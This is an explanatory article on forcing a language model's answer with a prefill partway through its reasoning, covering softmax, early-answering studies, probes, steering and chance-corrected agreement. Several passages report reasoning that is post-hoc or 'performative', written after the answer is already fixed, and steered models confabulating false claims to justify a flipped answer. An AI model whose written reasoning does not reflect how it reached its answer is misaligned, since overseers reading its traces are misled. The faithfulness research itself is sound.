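# Reading a language model's early decision with a prefilled answer, and how the prefill can distort the experiment

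## What a prefill is and why it can expose an early answer

A prefill is text that an experimenter writes at the start or in the middle of a language model's turn in a conversation. The model then continues from that text. Researchers use prefills to learn what a model would answer before it has finished, or even started, its written reasoning.

Suppose a model is asked which planet has the shortest year, with the options (A) Venus, (B) Mercury, (C) Mars and (D) Earth. A current model might write a few paragraphs about orbits and then name a letter. The experimenter instead starts the model's turn with the words "My tentative answer is" and has the model continue from there. Before the model writes its next word, it assigns a probability to every word it could write. The experimenter reads the probabilities of the four letters, which might be 92% for B, 4.6% for A and 1.7% each for C and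 D (the figures are invented). B is then the model's forced answer, the one it gives when a prefill makes it answer at once, with its reasoning cut off or never started. The exact words used to draw out the answer are called the answer prefix. Nobody seems to have published a test of this particular prefix. The published experiments use similar ones, mostly more direct.

### How a model comes to continue someone else's words

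A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lone capital letter is normally one token. Given some text, the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. This process doesn't record who wrote each token, so a word that the experimenter inserts goes through the same computation as a word that the model picked.

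A chat is one long text too, with special markers showing where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Normally the software gives the model the text up to and including the marker that opens the assistant's turn. With a prefill, it also includes the first few words of the assistant's answer. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for the interface (API) that programs use to send requests to the Claude models, gives an example much like the planet question. The user asks for the Greek name for the sun and offers three lettered options, and Claude's turn begins with "The best answer is (". The prefill ends with an open bracket because hardly anything but a letter can follow it.

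The model processes inserted text the same way it processes its own, but the insertion can still affect what follows. An inserted sentence can clash in style or opinion with what the model would have written, and Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that some recent models can tell inserted text from their own at better than chance.

Before answering, a reasoning model writes a reasoning trace (also called a chain of thought), the step-by-step text in which it works the problem out. A pair of thinking tags marks where the trace starts and stops. Ronacher (2026), in *What Is Reasoning*, stresses that the trace is ordinary text where the model has learned to put its scratch work, and that a parser separates it from the reply. The tags are tokens, so an experimenter can prefill them too. Ronacher describes how DwarfStar, software that runs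 DeepSeek's models, begins the model's turn with the opening tag to switch reasoning on or the closing tag to switch it off. After the closing tag, the model carries on as if the thinking were over.

The same method works partway through a model's reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) cut DeepSeek-R1's traces at intermediate points, added the closing tag followed by the first characters of a machine-readable record, `{"answer": "`, and let the model generate exactly one token. The original prompt had told the model to finish with a record in that format, so the prefix matched how its answer would have begun anyway. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) uses the same opening for its multiple-choice questions, after the same kind of instruction. So far, the method has mainly been used in studies like these, which compare an early answer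 with the final one.

A prefill can expose an early answer because, by the end of the prefix, the model has processed the question and whatever reasoning came before the cut. If that processing already favours Mercury, the next token can show the preference. Boppana and colleagues point out that a few more passes through the network happen before the answer comes out, and that the model can use them to combine what it has computed so far. A forced answer therefore reflects both the text up to the cut and whatever the model computes while it processes the prefix.

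After "The best answer is (", a model will produce a letter whether it strongly prefers B or has no preference at all, because little else would fit the sentence. The letter alone does not distinguish the two cases, which is one reason to look at the probabilities. Whether a high probability means that the model has "decided" depends in part on which of the word's several meanings is intended.

### Logits and probabilities

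The network's raw output is a score for each token in the vocabulary, called a logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax formula turns logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over all the tokens being compared. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, since a number added to every logit cancels out. In the planet example, logits of 5 for B, 2 for A and 1 each for C and D give the percentages above. B's logit is 3 higher than A's, so B is about $e^3 \approx 20$ times as likely as A.

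Experimenters choose which tokens go into the sum, and this choice is easy to overlook. *JET* (2026), a method for scoring candidate answers, sums over the whole vocabulary, while Boppana and colleagues sum over only the four letters. Suppose that after "My tentative answer is" a model gives 60% to the word "that", 30% to assorted other words and 10% to the four letters together, including 9% to B. B's probability is then 9% over the whole vocabulary and 90% over the letters alone. Both figures are correct, but the 90% assumes that the next token is one of the four letters, which has only a 10% chance of happening here.

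This is why the published prefixes tend to end in an open bracket or an open quotation mark. Boppana and colleagues say they chose their wording because it gave the highest rate of immediate answers with one of the four letters, and they recorded a letter's logit only if the letter was among the 20 most likely next tokens. "My tentative answer is" constrains the next token less, since "that", "the", a colon or "Mercury" could all follow it naturally. An experimenter who uses it should report what share of the total probability the letters received.

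Spelling variants cause a smaller version of the same problem. "Yes" and "yes" mean the same thing but are separate tokens, so *System1-Arena* (2026), a test of which decisions models can make without reasoning, adds their probabilities together and does the same for "No" and "no".

*GLiDE* (2026), which describes a model built to return one probability per option, lists three drawbacks of the simpler method of letting the model write its answer and reading that: each written token requires another pass through the network, someone has to parse the text, and the text does not directly give the probabilities of the options. The last drawback is the serious one for an experiment. A drop in B's probability from 92% to 60% is a large effect, but a model that always writes its most likely token would answer "B" both times.

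### Reading an answer out, and holding its form fixed

A prefill lets an experimenter get an answer at a point when the model would not otherwise have given one. It also holds the form of the answer fixed while the experimenter changes something inside the model.

As a model processes text, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something, such as the model's eventual answer, from those numbers. Boppana and colleagues trained one on DeepSeek-R1's activations over multiple-choice exam questions. Averaged over positions in the text, it predicted the model's final letter correctly 88% of the time. A simpler probe that looked at one token at a time was correct 32% of the time, and a copy of the better probe trained on random labels was correct 28% of the time, which is about chance. They trained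 the random-label copy to check that the better probe was reading information already in the activations rather than solving the questions itself. A probe is useful alongside a prefill because it adds no words to the model's text.

An internal feature is a direction or component in a model's activations that researchers take to represent something, such as a concept or a leaning towards an answer. They can test this interpretation by steering, which means adding to or subtracting from the activations along the feature's direction and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. The baseline is the condition without the intervention under study, and the size of an effect is the difference from this baseline.

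Suppose a researcher believes that a direction in a model's activations represents a leaning towards the first option listed. She runs the planet question twice, first without steering and then while pushing the activations along that direction. Without a prefill, the steered model might refuse, ramble or reason for twice as long, making the two runs hard to compare. If both runs are prefilled with "The best answer is (", she can compare the probability of A at the same position in the same sentence. If steering raises it from 5% to 40%, the effect seems to be 35 percentage points. Wang and colleagues note that research on model personas and introspection (models' reports on their own internal states) already combines prefills with steering.

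The model computes its next token from the whole text, including the last few words, which the experimenter wrote to elicit an answer. "My tentative answer is" implies that the speaker already has an answer but is not sure of it. This wording could change which letter gets the highest probability, or how large its lead is. An experimenter wants a neutral prefill, one that reveals the model's current answer without changing it, but nobody can establish that a prefill is neutral just by reading it.

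A prefix that pushes the model towards A can distort both uses of a prefill. When the aim is to read out an answer, the push makes the model look as if it had favoured A all along. When the aim is to measure steering, the push also contaminates the baseline, and comparing against that baseline doesn't necessarily cancel it. If the prefix has already raised the probability of A to 97%, steering towards A can add at most 3 percentage points, so a real feature will look inert.

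### Who can run the method

Anyone with a model's weights can do all of this. A researcher can download models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS and, on her own machine, cut a trace, insert words, read every logit or steer the model. Probes and steering always require this kind of access.

Prefilling is much harder through a company's API, and it has become harder over time. Wang and colleagues tested 75 combinations of model and provider, covering 14 laboratories. They sent each one assistant turns that broke off mid-sentence, such as "I prefer coffee because I", and checked whether the reply extended the sentence or started afresh. Only 23 combinations extended the sentence in all three trials. The models they went on to study included Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and three Claude 4.5 models.

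Anthropic's earlier prompting guide recommended prefilling as a powerful technique, but not with extended thinking, so researchers could not use a prefill on Anthropic's API to force an answer partway through Claude's native reasoning trace. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* now says that Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 return an error when given a prefilled turn, while Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and older models accept one. As of late November 2026, the API reference listed the end of life as November 30, 2026 for Sonnet 4.5 and January 22, 2027 for Opus 4.5. After that, Haiku 4.5 looks like the last Claude model on Anthropic's own API that accepts a prefill.

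Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) announces that Agno, a software framework, now automatically adds a user message whenever a conversation with one of these newer models ends on the assistant's turn. This is convenient for developers, but an experimenter using it would get normal-looking replies with no error to show that the prefill wasn't working. The model would be responding to the new user message instead of continuing the prefilled sentence.

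Even where prefills work, researchers may have limited access to a model's token probabilities and reasoning. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) reports that, at the time, Gemini exposed no token probabilities and ChatGPT only the five highest. Researchers can instead ask the same question many times and count the answers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.1, so users cannot get its answer before any reasoning, and Opus 5 allows users to disable thinking only at the "high" effort setting or below. Sonnet 5.5 has a setting that turns off thinking before the reply, but when it does think, the API omits the text by default and offers at most a summary. For closed models that did not accept a prefilled reasoning trace, Wang and colleagues wrote an opening thinking tag into the visible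 reply and continued from there, though they concede that this is not equivalent to the model's native hidden reasoning.

For models that don't accept a prefill, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, instead put "Answer:" at the end of the user's message in its tests, so the model's own turn starts empty. This works on any chat model, but unlike a prefill, it doesn't fix how the reply begins. The model can still open with "Let me work through this", repeat the word "Answer:", or reason in a hidden trace if the developer has left reasoning on. The experimenter therefore has to switch reasoning off where the API permits it, and discard or separately count replies that begin with anything other than an answer.

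## Forcing an answer part-way through the reasoning

A single forced answer covers only one point in a model's reasoning. If a researcher forces an answer after every sentence of the same reasoning trace, she can see when the answer changes and how much the model writes after the last change.

### The procedure

*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* sets out the procedure in a notation that fits most of the other experiments too. The context $C$ is everything the model receives before it starts to reason, including the question. The trace is a sequence of steps $R_1, \ldots, R_n$, and each step is one sentence. The model first writes its whole trace without interruption. Then, for every $i$ from 0 to $n$, the experimenter takes these steps:

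1. Keep the context and the first $i$ steps, and delete the rest of the trace.
2. Add the tag that closes the thinking.
3. Add the answer prefix $P$.
4. Let the model continue, and record its answer as $A_i$.

This gives a trajectory of answers, $(A_0, A_1, \ldots, A_n)$, where $A_0$ is the answer before any reasoning and $A_n$ is the answer after the whole trace. Every cut starts from the original trace, so forcing an answer after the second sentence doesn't affect the third.

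Suppose a model writes five sentences of 50 tokens each about a multiple-choice question, and its six forced answers are (B, B, C, C, C, C). The last switch is the last place where two neighbouring answers differ:

$$t^* = \max\{\, i : A_i \neq A_{i+1} \,\}$$

Here $A_1$ is B, $A_2$ is C and nothing changes afterwards, so $t^* = 1$. The new answer first appears after the second sentence. If $T_i$ is the number of tokens in the first $i$ sentences, the amount of text after the last switch is

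$$T_{\text{after}} = T_{\text{total}} - T_{t^*+1} = 250 - 100 = 150$$

which is 60% of the trace. If the answer never changes, $t^*$ is $-1$ by convention, and the formula counts the whole trace.

A real trajectory might include a brief flip, as in (B, B, C, B, B, B). The formula puts the last switch at the return to B, although the model gave B at the start and the end. To remove such flips, the researchers also smooth each trajectory, accepting a new answer only once it has held for $k$ steps in a row. With $k = 2$, this trajectory becomes B throughout. However, smoothing registers lasting changes late. In the (B, B, C, C, C, C) example, C would count only from the third sentence on, and the share of text after the switch would fall from 60% to 40%.

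### Early answering in 2023

The method goes back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which calls it early answering. The paper examines whether a model's written reasoning explains how it reached its answer. One worry was post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes after it has settled on a conclusion. If deleting the later sentences of the reasoning leaves the answer unchanged, those sentences were probably post-hoc.

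They tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight multiple-choice tasks. For each question, they collected 100 chains of thought, which averaged four sentences, and cut each one after every sentence. Their procedure differed from the 2026 version in one respect. After the cut, they requested "the single, most likely answer" in a new user message and began the model's reply with the prefill "The single, most likely answer is". This prefill is closer to "My tentative answer is" than most later ones are, because both present the answer as a best guess.

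They then counted how often the model gave the same answer with the shortened reasoning as with the complete reasoning. This agreement can be plotted against the share of the reasoning the model received, and the area over the curve summarizes the result. An area of 0 means the answer was the same at every cut, and a larger area means it depended more on the later sentences.

| Task | Area over the curve | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
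|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions from a civil-service exam) | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 88% | 90% |
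| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three science tasks, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA.

The area is only weakly related to how much the reasoning improved accuracy. LogiQA has the second-largest area, though reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, and on HellaSwag reasoning lowered accuracy by almost five points. Reasoning can change many answers without improving the score if it corrects about as many answers as it makes wrong.

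Lanham and colleagues also ran a version in which they inserted a mistake into the reasoning and let the model continue. The tasks ranked in nearly the same order, but the area was larger on all eight (0.07 instead of 0.02 on ARC Easy, for example). So even when the model would have given the same answer without the rest of its reasoning, an inserted mistake could sometimes lead it to a different one. A forced answer that stays the same wherever the reasoning is cut off therefore doesn't show that the text has no influence.

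To study model size, they compared only the answer given with no reasoning and the answer given after all of it. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. In addition problems with 2 to 16 numbers, the two answers also matched more often for larger models, and for easier sums. Their explanation is that a more capable model can more often answer without reasoning, and so relies on it less.

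They acknowledge that they had no independent way to see what happens inside the model, so early answering can rule out some ways an explanation might be unfaithful but can't prove that it is faithful. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) soon reused the test to compare ways of prompting. With ordinary chain-of-thought prompts, answers forced early in the reasoning already had a high average rate of agreement with the final answer.

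### How much agreement to expect by chance

Two unrelated answers to a four-option question will match 25% of the time if every letter is equally likely. A match rate of 40% is therefore less impressive than it sounds. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), which measures whether models agree with their own answers when they later evaluate them, corrects for this by rescaling the agreement so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1:

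$$\frac{p - p_0}{1 - p_0}$$

Here $p$ is the observed agreement and $p_0$ is the agreement expected by chance. AQuA has five options, so $p_0$ is 20%. The model kept its initial answer less than 40% of the time, which gives a corrected agreement below 0.25. The ARC tasks have four options and agreement above 90%, which gives a corrected agreement above 0.86. The correction therefore widens the gap between the tasks.

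Letters are not always equally likely, though. Cohen's kappa, which *MISHAP-Bench* (2026) uses to compare two sets of judgments about audio models, has the same formula but calculates $p_0$ from how often each label appears in each set. Suppose 70% of the forced answers are A and 10% are each of the other three letters, while 40% of the final answers are A and 20% are each of the others. Chance agreement is then $0.7 \times 0.4 + 3 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.34$. A match rate of 67% gives a kappa of 0.50, whereas assuming equally likely letters would give 0.56. Calculating kappa requires letter counts for both the forced and the final answers.

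High accuracy also produces agreement. On ARC Easy, the model was right 96% of the time both with and without reasoning, so the two answers could differ on at most about 8% of questions. A rate of change below 10% was therefore almost guaranteed. It only confirms what was already clear from the two accuracy figures, that the model could answer these questions without reasoning.

### How often the answer changes in reasoning models

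The 2023 chains of thought were a few sentences long. Reasoning models now write hundreds or thousands of tokens, often checking and revising their own work, so there is far more room for the answer to change. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* applied the procedure to four Qwen3 models with 4 to 30 billion parameters and to GPT-OSS-20B at two levels of reasoning effort. The researchers used 500 traces for the task with numeric answers and 1,000 for each of the other three tasks. These are the results for the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, with each pair of figures giving the raw trajectories first and the smoothed ones second:

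| Task | Answer prefix | Answer never changes | Tokens after the last switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, four options | `{"answer": "` | 58.6% / 67.0% | 555 / 867 |
| Mathematics with a one-token numeric answer | `\boxed{` | 19.4% / 23.5% | 847 / 1,193 |
| Writing a search query | a call to the search tool, up to the query | 53.5% / 63.0% | 148 / 107 |
| Choosing one tool from a list | an opening tool-call tag and `{"name": "` | 97.7% / 98.8% | 647 / 856 |

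All four prefixes begin a format that the model was already using. None of them describes the answer as tentative, likely or final.

The paper's headline figures are that Qwen3-4B's answer changes on only 32% of questions, and that the model writes another 760 tokens on average after the last change. Both figures are consistent with the smoothed trajectories. In the raw trajectories, the answer changes about 37% of the time when each trajectory counts equally, and the model writes 549 tokens after the last change, averaged over the four tasks. Smoothing makes a large difference because brief flips are common. On the mathematics questions, the answer changed about seven times per trace before smoothing and 1.6 times after.

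The 760 tokens also seem to describe only the questions where the answer changed at least once. If the answer never changed, the formula counts all the text in the trace as coming after the last switch. Nearly 98% of the tool-choice traces had no change, yet the paper reports that an average of 41% of the text came after the last switch for that task. So the average must leave out the unchanged traces or treat them differently. If it leaves them out, the figure understates how much text follows an answer that was there from the start.

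The 32% average also combines four tasks with very different results. The answer almost never changed when the model was choosing a tool, but it changed on about three-quarters of the mathematics questions. With more mathematics questions and fewer tool choices, the average would have been much higher.

Chance accounts for some of the gap between multiple choice and mathematics. A model that guessed afresh at every cut would almost never produce an unchanging trajectory, so guessing of that kind does not explain the 58.6%. But a model that gives the same letter whenever it is unsure would keep giving it until its reasoning reached an answer, which would be that same letter a quarter of the time. Correcting for four options lowers the 58.6% to about 45%, and the smoothed 67% to 56%. The correction is probably small for the mathematics questions, since many different numbers could be the answer.

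For search queries, the researchers counted two as the same answer if they scored at least 0.9 on a measure of similarity in meaning. When they stopped Qwen3-4B at random points, on average about a tenth of the way through its trace, its queries had an average similarity of 0.90 to those it wrote after full reasoning. Two queries that both restate the user's question will tend to pass this test, whether or not the model has worked anything out.

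Stopping the model early and measuring its accuracy directly tests whether the later text matters. Without any reasoning, Qwen3-4B lost 14.6 percentage points on multiple choice and 60.3 on mathematics. Stopping exactly at the last change of answer is impossible because identifying it requires the rest of the trace, so the researchers trained a probe to predict whether the current forced answer would match the final one. On multiple choice, stopping when the probe was confident enough saved 483 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Stopping at random saved about as many tokens but lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. A good part of the reasoning was therefore unnecessary, but which part varied from question to question.

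The pattern extends to harder questions, though on some of them less of the text comes after the answer settles. On problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, only 16% of the text came after the last raw switch, or 33% after smoothing. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, 49% of the smoothed trajectories never changed but accuracy was 5.2%, so a forced answer can stay the same throughout a trace and still be wrong.

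### The first right answer and the last change

Researchers don't agree on which point in a trajectory to look for. *Drop the Act* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, uses the first step at which the forced answer is correct. In the trajectory (C, B, B, C, C, C), where C is correct, that step comes before any reasoning, so all 250 tokens of the example trace come after it. Under the last-switch rule, only the final 100 tokens do.

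The first-correct rule is also more vulnerable to lucky guesses. A model that guesses independently at six cuts on a four-option question has an 82% chance of being right at least once ($1 - 0.75^6$). Successive answers from one model are not independent, so the real risk is lower, and lower still on tasks such as writing code, which *Drop the Act* also includes.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter rule for arithmetic problems. It places the turning point at the earliest position from which every later forced answer is correct, and finds that this is usually near the end of the trace. The models could often give the right answer straight after the question, but forced answers became less accurate partway through the working. The first-correct rule would have placed many of these traces' turning points at the very beginning.

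In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) report a different pattern across several families of reasoning models. They read the answer's logits at the end of each reasoning step and typically found a sharp transition from passing guesses to a stable, confident answer, often within a single step and well before the reasoning ended. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning traces by up to 55% with negligible loss of performance. The tasks may explain the difference, since a model works out a long sum digit by digit, whereas a single insight or recalled fact can settle many other questions.

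### Forced answers, probes and a reader of the trace

All these rules rely on the forced answer to measure what the model would say. Boppana and colleagues checked it against two other measures, using multiple-choice questions given to DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They predicted each model's final letter from the same partial traces with a forced answer, with their probe, and with a separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the trace so far and inferred which letter the reasoning was heading for. They told Gemini not to solve the question itself and to reply "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign.

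Accuracy in this experiment means matching the model's own final letter, whether or not that letter is correct. If forced answers and probes predict the final letter well before the reader can, the model's computation already contains information about its answer that the reader can't yet get from the text. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative, but say they don't mean that the model is deceiving anyone.

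The easier questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam set, and mostly test recall. On these, forced answers and probes did well from the start, while the reader caught up later. One question asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe gave option B a probability above 90% before the reasoning began. DeepSeek-R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, during which the probe's prediction did not change.

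The harder questions came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. On these, all three measures started much lower and improved together, as expected if the model is working out the answer in the text. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the measures improved over a trace, with a difference of 0 meaning that two measures improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between forced answers and the reader was 0.505 on the recall questions and 0.010 on the hard ones. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 0.334 and 0.185, a much weaker contrast between recall and hard questions.

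Chance may widen the early gap a little, because a forced answer is always a letter and so matches a quarter of the time even when the model is guessing. The reader can abstain, and if "N/A" counts as a miss, abstaining never produces a chance match. This can't explain the result on recall questions, where forced answers and probes were far above 25% at the start, but it matters when interpreting a smaller gap.

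Boppana and colleagues chose their answer prefix by how often the model followed it immediately with a letter. This rate measures whether the prefix gets an answer in the right format, but not whether it biases which letter the model gives. A prefix that pushed every uncertain answer towards A would still score well. The probe, which involves no inserted words, is better evidence for their method because it gave similar results to forced answers on both large models. On smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, however, forced answers often did much worse than probes.

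Boppana and colleagues also stopped the reasoning as soon as the probe was 95% confident, and took the probe's letter as the answer. They report in their summary that this saved 68% of DeepSeek-R1's tokens on the recall questions and kept 97% of its original accuracy. On the hard questions it saved only 33%, with no loss of accuracy. Most of the text on the recall questions was therefore not needed to get the answer right, which agrees with the results from forcing an answer early.

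### Forecasts made before any reasoning

Multiple choice makes answers easy to compare, but it also gives the model the candidate answers. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested forced answers on open questions about news events, such as which court would hold a particular hearing. They used Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a model trained for forecasting. The prefill was an empty thinking block and the tag that opens the answer, so the model had to answer without reasoning. The researchers ran each question ten times with this prefill and ten times with free reasoning, and used a language model to judge whether differently worded answers meant the same thing.

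On the main test set, the forced answer matched the most common free answer on 67% of questions. On two sets of questions from another news source, it matched on 64% and 56%. The model's stated confidence was nearly the same with and without reasoning (a rank correlation of 0.90 on the main set), and free reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the forced answer is a "near-exact" proxy for the model's eventual answer and confidence, and takes 50 to 70 times less compute.

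"Near-exact" describes the confidence and overall accuracy better than it describes the answers, a third of which differed. Accuracy barely changed because most of the differences didn't affect the score. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning led to the same wrong answer 72% of the time, a different wrong answer about a quarter of the time, and the right answer 4% of the time. Someone could use the forced answers almost as they are to measure how well the model forecasts, but not to find out what it will say about a particular court hearing.

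Open questions have no fixed chance rate, because it depends on how many answers are plausible, and the news articles usually included in the model's prompts narrow those to a few names. A more useful baseline is how often free runs agree with each other. Sarfati and colleagues measured this on the 8-billion-parameter version of the model. The share of a question's runs that gave its most common answer was 66% at the lowest sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random the model's choices are) and 30% at the highest. The main experiments used a temperature in between. If the 32-billion-parameter model is similar, a forced answer matches the usual free answer at least about as often as another free run would. The comparison is rough, because the models differ and the most common answer varies less than the answer from a single run. Still, it suggests that much of the 33% mismatch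 could be ordinary variation between runs rather than an effect of the reasoning.

The forced pass also shows how the probability is spread over the candidate answers, which Sarfati and colleagues measure by entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is 0 when one candidate has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads out. The invented probabilities for the planet question (92%, 4.6%, 1.7% and 1.7%) give an entropy of about 0.36, while four equally likely options would give 1.39. The model was right on about 56% of the forecasting questions in the lowest-entropy third and 13% of those in the highest-entropy third. Sarfati and colleagues used the entropy and a few related quantities to decide, for each question, whether to accept the forced answer or let the model reason. This saved 30% to 47% of the tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy. The method works even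 though forced answers often differ from free ones, because the spread of the probabilities gives some indication of when reasoning is worth the extra tokens.

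## What it means to say that the model has already decided

When a forced answer matches the final one, it is tempting to say that the model had already decided. That could mean any of four things about the model at the point of the cut:

1. The answer is readable: a probe can predict the eventual answer from the activations.
2. The answer is available: the model would give it if it had to answer now. A forced answer tests this.
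3. The answer is settled: further reasoning will not change it. This is commitment in the strict sense.
4. The early state is a cause: with a different early state, the final answer would have been different.

A probe can read an answer from a model's activations before the model is able to give that answer. Suppose a multiple-choice puzzle says that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1 more than the ball, then asks for the price of the ball. A small model picks 10 cents if it has to answer at once, but gets 5 cents whenever it works the sum out. A probe trained on many trick questions could learn to recognise them from the activations and predict "5 cents" before the model would say it.

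A model may give an answer when forced without having settled on it. Suppose an experimenter cuts a trace halfway and forces an answer, and the model gives B, which was also the original trace's final answer. She then lets the model continue freely from the same point 100 times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and 45 runs end in B, 30 in A and 25 in C. More than half the runs end in an answer other than B. She would not have found this by comparing the forced answer with the original trace alone.

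A settled answer may not depend on the early state. If a model is asked which planet has the shortest year, it might lean towards Mercury before it writes anything, and every continuation might end in Mercury. If a researcher erased that leaning, the model could still write that Mercury takes 88 days to orbit the Sun and Venus 225, and reach the same answer. An early leaning can also affect the answer without settling it, for instance by raising the chance that the model answers B from 25% to 40%.

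### Reading the answer before any reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether answers are readable before the reasoning starts and whether those early answers can have causal effects. They used five chat models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and four kinds of yes-or-no question. Each prompt contained four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:". The probe used the activations at the last colon, after the model had processed the question but before it had written anything. This phrase opens the model's response, so it is also a kind of prefill, though it prompts reasoning rather than an answer.

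The probe is simple. The researchers averaged the activations over the questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

A new question gets a high score if its activations point in the same direction as $w$. The researchers randomised which option was A and which was B, so the probe had to predict the content of the answer rather than its letter.

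The results are AUC scores, short for "area under the curve". The AUC is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random question that the model will answer "yes" than to a random question that it will answer "no". For example, if three "yes" questions score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two "no" questions score 0.5 and 0.1, the probe ranks five of the six possible pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.83. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1.

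| Task | AUC across the five models | Average accuracy gain from reasoning | Answers that changed without the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.988–1.000 | 1.2 points | 2–14% |
| Is the action socially acceptable? | 0.993–0.998 | −0.2 points | 0–2% |
| Is the sentence about sport plausible? | 0.808–0.961 | 9.4 points | 10–52% |
| Does the statement follow from the premises? | 0.688–0.878 | 9.7 points | 0–20% |

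The AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Cox and colleagues attribute the weaker results on logical deduction to the models' greater need for reasoning on that task, which would mean that the models compute the answer in the text. This explanation fits only some of the figures. Reasoning helped almost as much on the sport questions, where four of the five probes had an AUC above 0.9. On logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning (24 points) and had the best probe, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the worst.

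For the last column, the researchers took 50 questions that a model had answered correctly and forced an answer by replacing its reasoning with an ellipsis and the words "So the best answer is:". Comparing this column with the probe results shows that a more readable answer isn't always more available. On the sport questions, the probe for Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 0.956, yet the model's forced answer differed from its original one 52% of the time. On logical deduction, the probe for Qwen 2.5 3B had an AUC of only 0.690, but the model's forced answer never differed.

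The ellipsis prefix may explain part of the 52%. In a separate test, the researchers asked for the answer alone and removed the reasoning from the worked examples. Gemma 2 9B then got 77.8% of the sport questions right, compared with 89% when it reasoned. Even if the two sets of correct answers overlapped as little as possible, the model could answer about 75% of the questions it got right with reasoning without any reasoning. With the ellipsis, it kept only 48% of those correct answers. An ellipsis is an odd prefix to follow four examples full of reasoning, and it seems to have made the forced answers worse.

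When Cox and colleagues translated the probe's direction into the words it most favours, they mostly found general concepts, such as "impossible" for the anachronism questions. They do not think the direction stands for "my answer is yes". One anachronism question has a soldier at Iwo Jima speaking into his iPhone. A model could register that the iPhone doesn't belong there just by processing the sentence, and an observer could infer the eventual answer from that. Whether this counts as a decision depends partly on how the word is defined.

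### Steering along the probe's direction

To test whether the direction influences the answer, Cox and colleagues added it to the activations $x$ at one layer while the model wrote its reasoning and answer:

$$x' = x + \alpha w$$

The size of $\alpha$ sets how strong the push is, and the sign sets whether it is towards "yes" or "no". Every push was against an answer the model had originally got right.

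A large push in any direction can make a model start guessing, which flips about half of its answers to yes-or-no questions. As a control, the researchers therefore repeated the experiment with random vectors of the same length, each at right angles to $w$. These pushes also flipped answers, at rates that levelled off near 50%, but pushes along the probe's direction flipped more in every model and on every task. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, because random pushes had less effect on them.

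In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) describes this result as over half of the answers flipping. Cox and colleagues write that answers flipped "often", and the rate depends on how strong the push is. Since guessing alone would flip about half of the answers, the difference from the control is more informative than the total flip rate.

They then used GPT-5-mini to classify the reasoning that led to the flipped answers, looking for two faults in particular. In confabulation, the model states something false that supports the new answer. For example, one steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and its conclusion followed from that. In non-entailment, the premises are true but the conclusion does not follow. Another model correctly stated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

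Confabulation suggests that the push changes the answer through the text, while non-entailment suggests that it bypasses the text. In a random sample of 200 traces, however, the judge labelled 108 as having both faults, 47 as confabulation alone and 40 as non-entailment alone. Traces with both faults became more common as the push grew stronger, so some of them probably just show the model breaking down. When the judge labelled the same 200 traces a second time, it gave the same label 81.5% of the time.

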